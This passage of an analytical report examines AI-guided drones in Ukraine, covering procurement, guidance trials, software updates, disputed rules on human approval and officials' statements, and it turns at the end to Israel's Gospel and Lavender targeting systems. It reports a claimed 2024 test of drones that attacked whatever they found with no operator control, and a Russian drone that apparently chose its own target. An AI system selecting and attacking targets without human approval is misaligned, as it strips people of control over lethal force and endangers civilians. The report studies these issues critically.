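Units also buy equipment themselves through DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace that opened to 12 brigades in July 2025. By October 2026, more than 500 units were using it and had received over 1.4 million items, worth more than UAH 95 billion, from a catalogue of about 1,300 products. Items in stock arrive in eight days on average, according to RBC-Ukraine. Units pay from their budgets, and a related scheme lets them order equipment with points they earn for confirmed results in combat. That scheme supplied more than 181,000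 drones, robots and other items in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press.

Much of the choice about autonomy therefore lies with commanders. In August 2026 another state marketplace, Brave1 Market, offered 46 AI products, which the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says include target recognition and automatic terminal guidance. A brigade that is short of pilots can order recognition modules without anyone in Kyiv deciding that the whole army should rely on them. The ministry still influences the choice because it runs the marketplaces and decides which products to accept for service.

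### Orders and deliveries from 2024 to 2026

A headline about thousands of AI drones may refer to a promise, a signed contract or drones that soldiers already have. A well-documented example is the HF-1, a strike drone from the German company Helsing and its Ukrainian partner Terminal Autonomy. In November 2024, Helsing committed to supplying 4,000, according to Kyiv Independent's *German company to manufacture 6,000 AI-powered drones for Ukraine*. Airforce Technology reports that Germany pays for the drones and Ukraine's Defence Ministry oversees the contract. A German government list of 14 January 2025 included 600 of them, according to Rozouvan's *Germany sends more UAVs to Ukraine* (2025). By 17 July, eight months after the order, Helsing had delivered 1,950 and had 2,050 still to supply, according to European Pravda's *German company has delivered nearly 2,000 AI-guided kamikaze drones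 to Ukraine* (2025).

The evidence for the largest American order covers only the contract and planned deliveries. In July 2025 Auterion (2025), a software company with offices in Virginia and Munich, announced that it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits under a $50 million Pentagon contract, with shipments to begin that year. Khomenko (2025), in *Pentagon Supercharges Ukraine's Drones With 33,000 AI Guidance Systems*, cited the company's chief executive as saying that deliveries would be complete by the end of 2025. The contract works out at about $1,500 a kit, ten times the price that Makarchuk of Brave1 gave for a simple Ukrainian module, though the contract may cover more than the kits.

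Germany is also funding a larger order, for 50,000 Shrike FPV drones from the Ukrainian company Skyfall, each with Auterion's Skynode S module. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* that, according to an Auterion representative, deliveries had begun in July 2026. In *La société américaine Auterion va équiper 50 000 drones Shrike ukrainiens*, the French site Developpez.com values the contract at $100 million, which would be $2,000 a drone. The contract value is less certain than the number of drones.

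Janes reported that by February 2026 the Ukrainian government had asked a joint venture between Auterion and the Ukrainian company Airlogix for thousands of long-range drones. The factory near Munich had started production by September, according to Militarnyi's *German Auterion and Ukrainian Airlogix Begin Production of 5,000+ Drones for Ukraine* (2026). Helsing's newer HX-2 was in combat by then. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes Helsing as using German money to supply thousands of drones, but does not say how many have been delivered.

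| Date | Number and item | Supplier | Funder and value | Described function | Latest stage reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,000 AI-enhanced drones | Not named | Purchase by Ukrainian forces; value not given | Not specified | Purchase begun | CSIS |
| November 2024 | 4,000 HF-1 drones | Helsing, Terminal Autonomy | Germany; value not given | AI-equipped strike drone | 1,950 delivered by July 2025 | European Pravda |
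| Early 2025 | 6,000 HX-2 drones | Helsing | Germany; value not given | Resists jamming; one operator can control a swarm | In combat use by July 2026; number delivered not given | Kyiv Independent, DW |
| July 2025 | 33,000 guidance kits | Auterion | US Defense Department; $50 million | Tracks and strikes moving targets from up to 1 km | Contract; shipments due to start in 2025 | Auterion |
| July 2026 | 50,000 Shrike drones with guidance | Skyfall, Auterion | Germany; reportedly $100 million | Operator designates a target, drone flies into it | Deliveries begun | Rozouvan |
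| September 2026 | More than 5,000 long-range drones | Airlogix, Auterion | Germany; about €300 million | Strikes targets despite jamming | In production, due by mid-2027 | Militarnyi |
| September 2026 | Guidance modules from six companies; number not given | Not named | Not given | Acquires and strikes a moving vehicle | Recommended for purchase | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |

The numbered orders add up to about 108,000 drones and modules over nearly three years. On Molloy's estimate for 2025, Ukraine uses that many drones of all kinds in about 16 days. Foreign governments are paying for some 98,000 of them, but that share probably reflects publicity more than who buys most of Ukraine's guidance. Donors and their suppliers announce each order, whereas purchases by Ukrainian units are counted only within the marketplace totals. The table is also a poor guide to how many guided drones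 are flying, since even the official totals for contracts and deliveries can diverge widely. By RBC-Ukraine's account, the agency's contracts for FPV drones rose by 54 percent in 2026, while deliveries rose almost 3.7-fold.

German and American money funds these weapons, but acquiring them is also Ukrainian policy. Ukraine's Defence Ministry oversees the HF-1 contract, and its government asked for the long-range drones. Ukraine also buys fibre-optic drones, which do not relieve the pilot of work. When the world price of optical fibre rose sharply in 2026, the ministry introduced a way to adjust the price in existing contracts for these drones so that supplies would continue.

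None of the public descriptions of these orders clearly describes a drone that chooses its own target. Auterion came closest in its 2025 announcement, where it claimed that its kits turn manually flown drones into "autonomous weapons systems capable of AI-driven targeting". A year later its representative called the Shrike a "precision guided and software defined weapon", and Rozouvan explains that the operator designates the target on the camera image. That is terminal guidance, and the earlier wording looks like salesmanship, although it would be accurate if the software could also pick targets.

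### The September 2026 trials

In September 2026 the Defence Ministry's innovation directorate and Brave1 announced the results of trials of automatic guidance against moving ground targets. The two bodies described the trials as the first large-scale ones to use a single scenario and clear criteria. Seven companies took part, using multirotor drones with propellers more than 10 inches in diameter and a payload capacity of at least two kilograms.

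Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. The pilots took their hands off the controls for the attack. Each team had up to three attempts and passed if it hit the vehicle at least twice. Six of the seven teams passed, and the organisers recommended their systems for purchase, which does not guarantee a contract. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence did not publish the number of hits or the companies' names.

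The pass mark filters out poor systems, but passing does not show that a system is reliable. If each attempt is independent, a system that hits half the time has an even chance of passing, and one that hits 80 percent of the time passes about 90 percent of the time. Six passes in seven would fit a typical hit rate of around 75 percent, which matches what CSIS heard in its interviews, but with at most 21 flights the true rate could be much higher or lower. The organisers did not mention jamming, decoys or trees, and trees had troubled earlier software.

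It is unclear whether a person had to confirm the target. The ministry says the drone detects and acquires the vehicle, then strikes "in fully autonomous mode". LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) gives Brave1's account, in which the drone acquires the target independently and strikes it without the operator's involvement. Taken literally, these accounts mean that the software found and attacked the vehicle without anyone approving the choice. But "acquire" could also cover a pilot who sees the vehicle on her screen, locks on and only then lets go of the controller, which is ordinary terminal guidance. This reading is plausible because the pilot was holding the controller until that moment. The ministry also stated in the same announcement that a human still decides whether to strike.

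On either reading, the published pass criteria did not require the pilot to confirm the target. A team that hit the vehicle twice would have met them whether or not its pilot had checked the target. The organisers had already chosen the vehicle, and the accounts mention no other traffic, so a system that attacked the first vehicle it recognised could have done as well as one that waited for approval.

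To test human control, an examiner could send a farmer's van along the same road and see which vehicle the drone attacked, or tell the pilot to call off the attack when the drone was 300 metres away. These tests need little extra equipment, and the drones fly slowly enough to allow time for them.

### What the published requirements leave out

Ukraine has publicly described what it requires of drones in several places, including the trials and the ministerial order behind the March 2026 procedure. According to Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, the NACP, the order bases the army's requirements on battlefield data and on effectiveness that units have verified in combat. The agency had warned that officials had too much discretion and that naming particular products in the requirements invited abuse. The ministry's account of the procedure also stresses effectiveness and preventing corruption.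 None of these descriptions includes a requirement that a person confirm the target, that the operator be able to abort, or that a lawyer review the weapon.

Ukraine may have such requirements without having published them. The specifications for closed tenders are not public, and a secret annex could require an abort button. Additional Protocol I also requires Ukraine to review new weapons but not to publish the results, so it may carry out these reviews without announcing them. The ministry may also consider human confirmation too obvious to list, because it has a general rule that a human decides whether to strike.

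Even when specifications are public, disputes over them may be about contracts rather than civilian protection. In September 2026 LB.ua reported on a tender for fibre-optic drones in which the manufacturer General Cherry accused the procurement agency of possibly tailoring the specification to one product. Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer who raises money for drones, accused the company of trying to wreck the tender. Nobody in that market has as strong a reason to press for requirements that protect civilians as manufacturers have to contest requirements that lose them contracts.

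The incentives the ministry has published reward hits. Suppose one company adds a second radio so that the pilot can call off an attack despite light jamming, which makes its drone heavier and more expensive. A competitor leaves the radio out and achieves slightly more hits for the same money. If the ranking counts only successful strikes, the competitor's drone ranks higher, the General Staff puts it on the list, and units order more of it. The army then loses some of its ability to abort attacks, though no official decided that it should. An official who noticed might once have favoured the first drone, but the new procedure exists partly to reduce such discretion.

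The ranking may protect civilians to some extent. A drone that hits debris or the wrong vehicle should earn its maker nothing, which gives makers a reason to improve target recognition. But unless the ministry deducts points for harm to civilians, a drone that hits a farmer's van might count the same as one that misses an army truck. The ministry's published description of the ranking does not mention any such deduction.

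### How an update can change a drone after purchase

Even a complete record of purchases would not reliably show how autonomous Ukraine's drones are, because the software can change after the army has paid for them. Suppose a brigade receives a hundred drones, each with a camera and a small computer that can steer it. At first the software only follows a target that the pilot has marked. An update adds a recognition program that draws boxes around vehicles, and the pilot chooses one. Another update allows the drone to attack the vehicle it recognises with the most confidence if the radio link drops before the pilot has chosen. The drone is now an autonomous weapon system, but its hardware is unchanged and the purchase record still lists it as an FPV drone with terminal guidance.

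Ukrainian companies can already make frequent changes. According to CSIS, they train small recognition models that run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly as conditions change. The makers of Zvook, a network of microphones that detects incoming drones and missiles, need about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type of aircraft, and then upgrade every station remotely. The ministry's Avengers Labs platform lets companies train models for drones on five million labelled battlefield images, which the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says include tanks, artillery and infantry. In these examples, retraining improves recognition but does not remove the pilot's approval. But retraining alone can change one of the limits on a weapon, the types of target it will attack, if the new model recognises soldiers on foot and the old one recognised only vehicles.

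Two other facts reported in the CSIS study make such changes hard to trace. When the study appeared in 2025, Ukraine had no formal definition of autonomy or of an autonomous weapon system, so purchasing officials had no official category for such weapons and no agreed point at which an update would change a weapon's category. Developers also encrypt the onboard software to stop Russia from copying it, which makes it harder for an outside investigator examining wreckage to establish which version was running and whether it required approval.

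Updates cannot improve a drone's camera or chip, so the hardware in a contract roughly indicates how autonomous software could make the drone. To know what a drone did on a particular day, an investigator would need its software version and settings as well as the contract. The ministry could ask manufacturers to record the version and settings, and to resubmit a product whenever an update lets it operate without a decision the pilot used to make. Updates can also restore human control without the army buying new drones. On drones with suitable software, a new version could require the pilot to confirm the target before the dive or limit the search to a smaller area.

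## Ukraine's rule on human control, and what its officials say

When Ukraine's Defence Ministry announced the results of its guidance trials in September 2026, it added that a human still decides whether to strike. The assurance is clear, but it was one line in an announcement about something else, and the ministry could omit it next time. An order that binds soldiers would be a firmer commitment, especially if it dated from before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, when Ukraine had less reason to keep the option of using autonomous drones.

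### Few specific promises before February 2022

Before the invasion, Ukraine had general duties but apparently no specific commitment on autonomous weapons. It was a party to Additional Protocol I and, as a member of the CCW, had joined the consensus on the 11 guiding principles of 2019. Its soldiers were also subject to Order No. 164 of March 2017, in which the Defence Ministry approved an instruction on carrying out international humanitarian law. The order evidently did not settle how much autonomy a drone may have, because *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), Geneva Call's booklet of guidelines for Ukrainian forces, cites it as part of its legal basis but warns of a "lack of clear regulations" on unmanned systems.

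There is no sign that Ukraine promised before the war that a person would approve every strike, so critics cannot accuse it of dropping such a promise. Even when the ministry wrote its 2017 order, a war was already under way in the east. Russia's aggression began in 2014, as Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's New Voluntary Report on the Implementation of IHL* (2025) points out.

### What Ukraine told the UN in 2025

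In 2025 Ukraine sent the UN Secretary-General its views on military AI and a list of the international texts it had supported. It had backed the documents from the first two REAIM summits and the Political Declaration, which it apparently joined after November 2023. It had also signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and a statement from the 2025 Paris AI summit, neither of which is mainly about weapons. Ukraine had co-sponsored all three General Assembly resolutions on AI up to that point.

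Every text on the list dates from 2023 or later. By then Ukraine already knew how jamming affected its drones and how short of pilots it was, so it cannot claim that it failed to foresee the pressures of war. It also had good reason to accept only commitments it could keep during the war. None of the texts requires a Ukrainian pilot to approve each attack. The strongest relevant wording is probably the Seoul document's "appropriate human involvement", which leaves a government at war wide discretion.

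The submission then lists six risks. One is that competition in military AI will start a new arms race and lead to "fully autonomous weapon systems operating without human intervention". Another is that people could lose control over critical military processes by relying too much on AI. Ukraine also warned that hasty use of immature AI, especially AI that is poor at identifying targets, may cause indiscriminate effects and more civilian casualties.

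Ukraine warned about the arms race but did not promise not to build fully autonomous weapons, and its warning would be just as accurate if Ukraine were one of the competitors. It also wrote that it uses military AI exclusively for self-defence under the UN Charter, but a drone that chose its own targets while defending Ukrainian territory would fit that description. The warning about flawed target identification is more useful to anyone who wants to hold Ukraine to its word, because if a Ukrainian drone with poor recognition software attacks a bus, the government cannot say that nobody had thought of the danger.

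### The Defence Ministry's ban

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from August 2026, states that the Defence Ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages of interception. It also states that Ukraine has "no official policy or framework" on deploying autonomous weapons that use AI, which is hard to reconcile with the first statement.

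Other accounts word the ban differently. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (June 2026) describes a prohibition on "fully autonomous targeting at the final stage". In August, Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, wrote in the same journal that Ukraine prohibits using AI in the final stage of interception. Under the first wording, a drone pilot can mark a truck and leave the dive to the software, but the second would forbid terminal guidance altogether.

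Mako's version of the ban cannot be right if it covers strikes on ground targets. The ministry recommended six guidance systems for purchase in September 2026, and it wants AI on every drone at the front. In June it said publicly that, when the target is an air defence position, the AI identifies the launcher or radar, "automatically designates the target" and adjusts the drone's control surfaces for the dive (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*, 2026). The AI also compares shapes, surfaces and engine heat to tell real equipment from decoys. The ministry did not mention an operator's approval in that passage. The practice would breach every version of the ban if the drone attacks whatever the software designates, but only Mako's if an operator confirms the designation first.

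| Reported or recommended rule | Source | Terminal guidance on a target the pilot picked | Drone that picks and attacks a target without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fully autonomous operation; a person verifies the target | UNITED24 Media | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No fully autonomous targeting at the final stage | Small Wars Journal, June 2026 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No AI during the final stage of interception | Small Wars Journal, August 2026 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
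| No official policy or framework | UNITED24 Media | Allowed, within humanitarian law | Allowed, within humanitarian law |
| Meaningful human control over selecting and engaging the target | Geneva Call | Allowed, but the operator should be able to suspend the strike | Contrary to the guidelines |

The word "interception" suggests that the reported ban may apply only to interceptor drones. The word usually refers to attacks on aircraft, and Ukraine uses interceptor drones against the Shahed, Russia's long-range attack drone. Such a rule would not cover strikes on trucks. UNITED24 Media, however, mentions the ban while discussing an attack on soldiers, so its reporter evidently took it to be broader. The three accounts of a ban may also have a common origin, since they all discuss the same *New Scientist* article of 10 June 2026 and use similar phrases. If so, they would count as one piece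 of evidence.

Nobody appears to have published an official text of the rule. The two statements in UNITED24 Media could both be true if the ministry has an internal instruction that forbids fully autonomous strikes but no wider framework on who reviews such weapons or what counts as verification. The "rule" may also be only a common practice that journalists have reported as a prohibition. An analyst interviewed for GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, around March 2025, called human involvement "almost an official position". The analyst knew of no legislation or formal strategy, only a white paper from the digital ministry with no legal force and a stated aim of not limiting military AI.

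There is better evidence for the practice than for the rule. In October, soldiers in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) said that people still decide whether to attack, as the ministry had said a month earlier. Until the text of a rule appears, the ban is best treated as a description of what Ukrainian forces normally do, closer in authority to a ministerial remark than to a military order.

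The analyst explained the practice by saying that no branch of the forces he or she had spoken to yet trusted the technology. Engineers could already combine a chip for recognising targets with another for flying the drone, but the software made too many mistakes and raised too many false alarms. If distrust is the main reason to keep a person in the loop, that reason will weaken as the software improves.

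### Guidelines by the drone forces' lawyers

The closest thing to a written Ukrainian rule is the booklet from Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation that trains fighters in the law of war. It appeared in Ukrainian at the end of 2025. Two of its four authors are lawyers at the command of the Unmanned Systems Forces, the military's drone branch, and one of them heads the command's legal department. The ministry's legal department advised on the booklet.

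Even so, the booklet is not an order. It is recommended "for study and application", and Geneva Call's *Resources* page classes it as training material. A pilot who ignores it may still break the law of war, because much of it restates binding law.

The guidelines go further on autonomous systems than any international text Ukraine has endorsed. Decisions on both the target and the moment of an attack "must remain under meaningful human control". Operators should use autonomous systems only where they know how many civilians are present, can monitor the area continuously and can intervene if circumstances change. They may not use them in densely populated areas except in cases of imperative military necessity. Each system should go through a legal review and technical certification before combat, with a check that the means of stopping it works.

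Under the guidelines, an autonomous system that loses its link, for example because of jamming, should switch to a safe mode, which may mean returning to base, shutting down or neutralising itself. A drone following this rule could not go on to attack a target behind the jammers. The guidelines define an autonomous system as one that can both select and attack targets, so the rule does not clearly apply to a drone whose pilot has already picked the target. But another guideline, for all unmanned systems, advises operators to keep watching during the attack so that they can suspend it at once. A pilot who locks on to a truck and then loses the picture cannot do that. Ukraine's most common form of AI guidance is therefore in tension with its own lawyers' advice.

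The checklist for crews at the back includes an item that the operator "retains final decision on engagement". The crew may not launch until it has confirmed every item "or a superior commander's authorisation is obtained". Read literally, this allows a commander to authorise a launch with the human-control box empty. The exception is probably meant for urgent missions in which a crew cannot complete every check, since the checklist elsewhere requires human control for all autonomous functions, but a commander under pressure might prefer the literal reading.

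### Officials' remarks from 2024 to 2026

Senior officials were describing autonomy as the next stage of the war while the drone forces' lawyers were writing about human control. The most prominent of these officials was Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the Ministry of Digital Transformation from 2019, became defence minister in January 2026 and lost that post in July.

In an interview with the German outlet Welt, apparently in 2024, he described systems then in testing that could capture a target and direct a drone at it, according to Ukrinform's *Prototypes of AI drones may appear on battlefield before year-end*. In July 2025, he said in RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* that the mission was to make remote operation as widespread as possible and "eventually implement autonomy", though he acknowledged that fully autonomous drones might be years away. That autumn he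 told Resilience Media that the priority was still to bring a drone to its target when the connection fails.

In the same July interview, Fedorov said he wanted operators to be able to control a drone from any city in the country. A pilot who moves from a cellar near the front to an office in Lviv is out of danger but still makes all the same decisions. Much official enthusiasm for robots is about protecting people in this way, though it is easily mistaken for a wish to let machines decide whom to kill. As defence minister in 2026, Fedorov announced an interceptor that automates 95 percent of the process of downing Shahed drones. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*, the operator still selects the target.

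In spring 2026 other officials spoke in broader terms. Brigadier General Andrii Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief, told a conference on drone autonomy that the future of the battlefield depends on system integration and automated decision-making, according to Ukrinform's *Battlefield future depends on full system integration and decision automation*. He was describing how air defence, reconnaissance and weapons could work as one system. The automated decisions in such a system might include whether to strike, or might be limited to which unit receives which report.

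Among Ukrainian officials' statements, Kyrylo Budanov's remarks at the Kyiv Security Forum on 23 April 2026 come closest to calling for machines that choose targets. Budanov, then head of the Office of the President and a former military intelligence chief, argued that both sides had nearly exhausted the potential of existing control technology, so more drones alone would not fundamentally change the battlefield (also reported in Euromaidan Press, *A surprise for the enemy*, 2026). He said Ukraine needed "autonomous systems that can identify targets and manoeuvre independently" (translation from Hollingworth, *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment*, 2026). He added that such systems already existed and would soon surprise the enemy.

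In his remarks at the forum, Budanov mentioned identifying a target and manoeuvring towards it, but not the decision to attack, which comes between those steps. His description could fit either a Hornet that marks a truck and waits for approval or a drone that attacks the truck unaided. He spoke of a transition to autonomy without saying that a person would keep the final decision, which is a notable omission if the ministry had a firm rule on the point. But he did not call for an end to human approval either, and he had no authority to change a Defence Ministry rule.

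Fedorov's claims grew more sweeping while he was defence minister. In May he said that robotic systems would eventually do all the fighting and that the strip along the front where drones kill anything that moves would empty of people, according to The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots*. The Ukrainian site razomua.media quotes him as saying in the same interview that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and would protect the countries that have them. A government that sees autonomous weapons as its ultimate protection is unlikely to give them up in a treaty. Fedorov's view also contrasts with Ukraine's 2025 submission, which listed the emergence of fully autonomous weapons as a danger to peace.

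President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov on 15 July. He gave no public explanation, but observers pointed to friction with the commander-in-chief and to Fedorov's plans to overhaul the ministry (Livingstone, 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine's defense minister in major government shake-up*). Nothing suggests that the president objected to autonomous weapons. In an interview at the end of July, Fedorov predicted that Ukraine would keep relying on technology (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Parliament appointed Yevhen Khmara to succeed him on 19 August, according to the newspaper KP.UA. Under Khmara, the ministry repeated that a human decides whether to strike.

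On 26 September Fedorov launched a private venture, the "Army of Robots", with the slogan "Robots should fight, not people." YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) reports that he wants a humanoid robot to strike a Russian soldier within six months, and robots and drones under shared algorithms to take a Russian position without infantry within a year. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, also covered the launch. By then Fedorov no longer spoke for the state, and he was raising money. His plans are evidence of what an influential former minister thinks the war needs, but they do not change Ukraine's commitments.

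### The reported "Terminator" test

The claim that most directly contradicts Ukraine's assurances comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who told *New Scientist* that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. Smith describes him in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* as a professional gamer and wealthy game entrepreneur with a drone start-up. Kokhanovskyy made the remarks at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*. *New Scientist* published the story on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

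Kokhanovskyy said that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024. Mako places the attack at Chasiv Yar, just west of Bakhmut, around the middle of the year. According to the technology site Futurism, the drones were built to fly to the front, loiter for about ten minutes and then enter "terminator mode", in which an onboard AI model searched a defined area and attacked what it found. The operators had no video and could not call the drones back. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Pilots later inspected the area with other drones, and he reported that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck.

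If one drone hit each of those targets, seven of the ten drones are unaccounted for. They may have struck the same targets, crashed, or hit something the inspection missed. There is no video from the attack, so perhaps nobody knows what happened to them.

Kokhanovskyy is the only named source for the test, which the Ukrainian government has not confirmed. UNITED24 Media describes his statements as the only evidence that soldiers have died in this way. He has an interest in the subject because he thinks Ukraine should relax its rules, and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs a person only at the last step. Being first with a fearsome weapon is also good publicity. On the other hand, he volunteered the story at an embassy event, where inventing an attack that sounds illegal could have embarrassed his hosts, and he did not claim a great success. The test is plausible,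 since the components existed in 2024.

If the account is true, Ukrainian developers could build a weapon with a human out of the loop by 2024, and somebody was willing to use it on people. A company can hardly send ten armed drones across the front without help from a military unit, so at least one commander probably knew. Ukraine would also have warned the UN about fully autonomous weapons in 2025 after Ukrainians had already tried one, although the diplomats who wrote the submission may not have known.

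The attack would not show that the Defence Ministry approved it, or that Ukraine had abandoned a rule. Nobody has established when the ban took effect. If it came after the test, the test did not breach it, and the ministry may even have introduced the ban in response. If the ban already existed, the test could have been a breach by one unit or an exception that the ministry granted for a trial, and only an exception would be much evidence of state policy. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial. A single attack is also compatible with CSIS's finding, in its study of Ukraine's military AI, that Ukrainian forces were not yet using AI in fully autonomous modes. An order authorising the test, or proof that senior officers saw the results and allowed more such attacks, would change this assessment.

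Whether the test was lawful is a separate question. If the software really attacked everything it saw, it would have attacked a medic, a wounded soldier or someone surrendering, which would be unlawful even without a promise about human control. Ukraine would have a stronger defence if the software recognised only certain military targets, or if there was good reason to think that no protected people were in the area. Kokhanovskyy's description supports the first possibility, but he was talking to reporters and had reason to make the weapon sound deadly.

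### Whether limits are a luxury of peacetime

Some defenders of autonomous weapons would say that the ban is the real mistake. Only states at peace, on this view, can afford to insist that a person approve each strike. The argument needs five premises:

1. Ukraine is fighting for its existence.
2. Russia will use autonomous weapons whatever Ukraine does.
3. Ukraine needs the advantage that such weapons give.
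4. Human approval costs it that advantage.
5. A state fighting for its existence may set aside a limit with such a cost.

Few people would deny that Ukraine's existence is at stake. The evidence about Russia has also grown stronger. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that investigators found no antenna in the wreckage of the Russian drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Without one, no operator could have steered the drone by radio or stopped it. Its software had apparently chosen the propane tanks as the target, but the drone missed them and hit a wall near the people sheltering there. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the onboard computer was an Nvidia model that is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. Ukraine therefore cannot count on a chip shortage to hold Russia back.

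The claim that Ukraine needs autonomous weapons often rests on evidence that it needs AI in general. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's new AI centre, told AP in April 2026 that AI is "not only a competitive advantage. It's about our survival." He also argued that democracies cannot protect peace without AI. He may well be right, but AI includes terminal guidance, translation and software that sorts drone footage, all of which can leave the decision to strike with a person. An argument for autonomous weapons would have to show that Ukraine's survival depends on removing that person, and the analyst who spoke to GZERO Media found that Ukraine's forces did not want to do that.

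Requiring human approval is almost no hindrance when a pilot has a cable or can lock on early. It is a serious hindrance only when jamming cuts the link before any target comes into view. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, doubts that approval achieves much. He told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. That is a reason to give operators more time and better information, or to drop a requirement that has become a formality, but it is not evidence that an attack nobody has checked is just as safe.

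The main dispute is over what a state may do to survive. Hoskins also said that "when facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible". This is a reasonable prediction about governments, but it does not show that they are entitled to act that way. The usual reply is that the laws of war were written for war. The Ukrainian Red Cross's *How International Humanitarian Law Applies to Modern Means and Methods of Warfare* explains that this law already balances military necessity against humanity. A government that invokes necessity to escape the law therefore counts necessity twice. The rules on protecting civilians also still apply if the enemy breaks them or started the war. If they lapsed, they would protect nobody in the wars where people need them most, since each side usually believes that it is the victim.

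The law supports the survival argument slightly more than this reply suggests. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake, and lawyers have argued about that passage ever since. But the court also held that any use of nuclear weapons must comply with humanitarian law, so its opinion offers weak support for exempting drones from that law.

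Humanitarian law does not expressly require a person to approve each strike, so a defender of autonomous drones could accept all of it and object only to the ministry's ban. Replying that the law was written for war does not by itself defend human approval. The Geneva Call guidelines link the law to human control by arguing that people must keep control in order to prevent or stop unlawful attacks. That argument depends on what software can do. If a drone cannot tell a truck full of shells from a truck full of families, a person needs to make the distinction, even in wartime.

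Ukraine adopted most of its limits during the war, so it is also misleading to call them peacetime luxuries. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has openly suspended some rules that it considers unsuited to wartime. It lifted flight rules for single-use and small drones for the duration of martial law and three months afterwards, according to its *Ministry of Defence simplifies regulations for using UAVs*. No similar suspension of human approval has come to light. In August 2025 Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha proposed adding to the law of war, saying that Ukraine's experience allowed it to initiate new provisions that would fill gaps, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Ukraine's *Ukraine's bitter experience allows us to initiate new provisions* (2025).

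Ukraine depends on foreign weapons, so restraint has practical value for it. In late 2024 the Defence Ministry published a 122-page report on how it applies humanitarian law. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *Presentation of the Voluntary Report on the Implementation of International Humanitarian Law* calls it the first such report by the defence ministry of a country in full-scale war. Lieutenant Colonel Inna Zavorotko, one of the ministry's lawyers, said the report shows partners they can rely on Ukraine when they supply weapons, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Delivery of humanitarian aid by drone and evacuation of civilians*. Ukraine also wants to join the European Union and NATO, and Swissinfo's *How Ukraine's army is learning to protect civilians* gives this as a reason for the country's attention to the law. If a Ukrainian drone with nobody in control killed a busload of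 civilians, the country could lose more in foreign support than the drone had gained at the front.

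## Human approval of machine-suggested targets in Israel's campaigns

In Israel's air campaigns, the weak point in human control is the approval of targets. This comes earlier than in Ukraine, where the main threat is that the pilot loses contact with the drone. Israeli officers approve or reject the targets that software suggests, but how carefully they check them is disputed. The dispute centres on two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

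In July 2023, The Japan Times (2023) reported that the Israeli military was using AI to recommend targets for air strikes and a second system, Fire Factory, to assign approved targets to aircraft and propose a schedule. A military official said that human operators vetted and approved each target and raid plan. This was only an official's remark to a newspaper, but it predates the war and the conduct now in dispute.

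### From a phone to an air strike

The Israeli military, the IDF (2024), describes its procedure in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which it last updated in October 2026. Suppose that a man in Gaza City often calls phones that belong to known Hamas members. Under the procedure, his case would go through these steps:

1. Intelligence units collect data, such as intercepted calls, aerial images, informants' reports and captured documents.
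2. Software links the records and draws an analyst's attention to the man.
3. The analyst examines the evidence independently and decides whether he belongs to an armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities. She may not rely on the software alone.
4. An authorised intelligence officer approves or rejects her finding.
5. Other staff estimate how many civilians a strike would kill and consider precautions, such as a different munition or time.
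6. A commander weighs the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians, for this strike and not for a whole category of strikes, and decides.
7. The air force carries out the strike.

At least three people therefore have to agree. The commander must take legal considerations into account, but the published procedure does not state that a lawyer examines every target. It also sets no minimum time for any step, so an analyst who spends half a minute on the man's case has still completed the third step.

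### What Gospel and Lavender do

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other fixed targets, while Lavender helps build profiles of people, according to IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona. Israel's military first used Gospel in operations in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 its new "machine" produced 100 a day. His remarks appear in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call that draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. These sources said Gospel recommends, among other things, attacks on private homes where suspected militants live.

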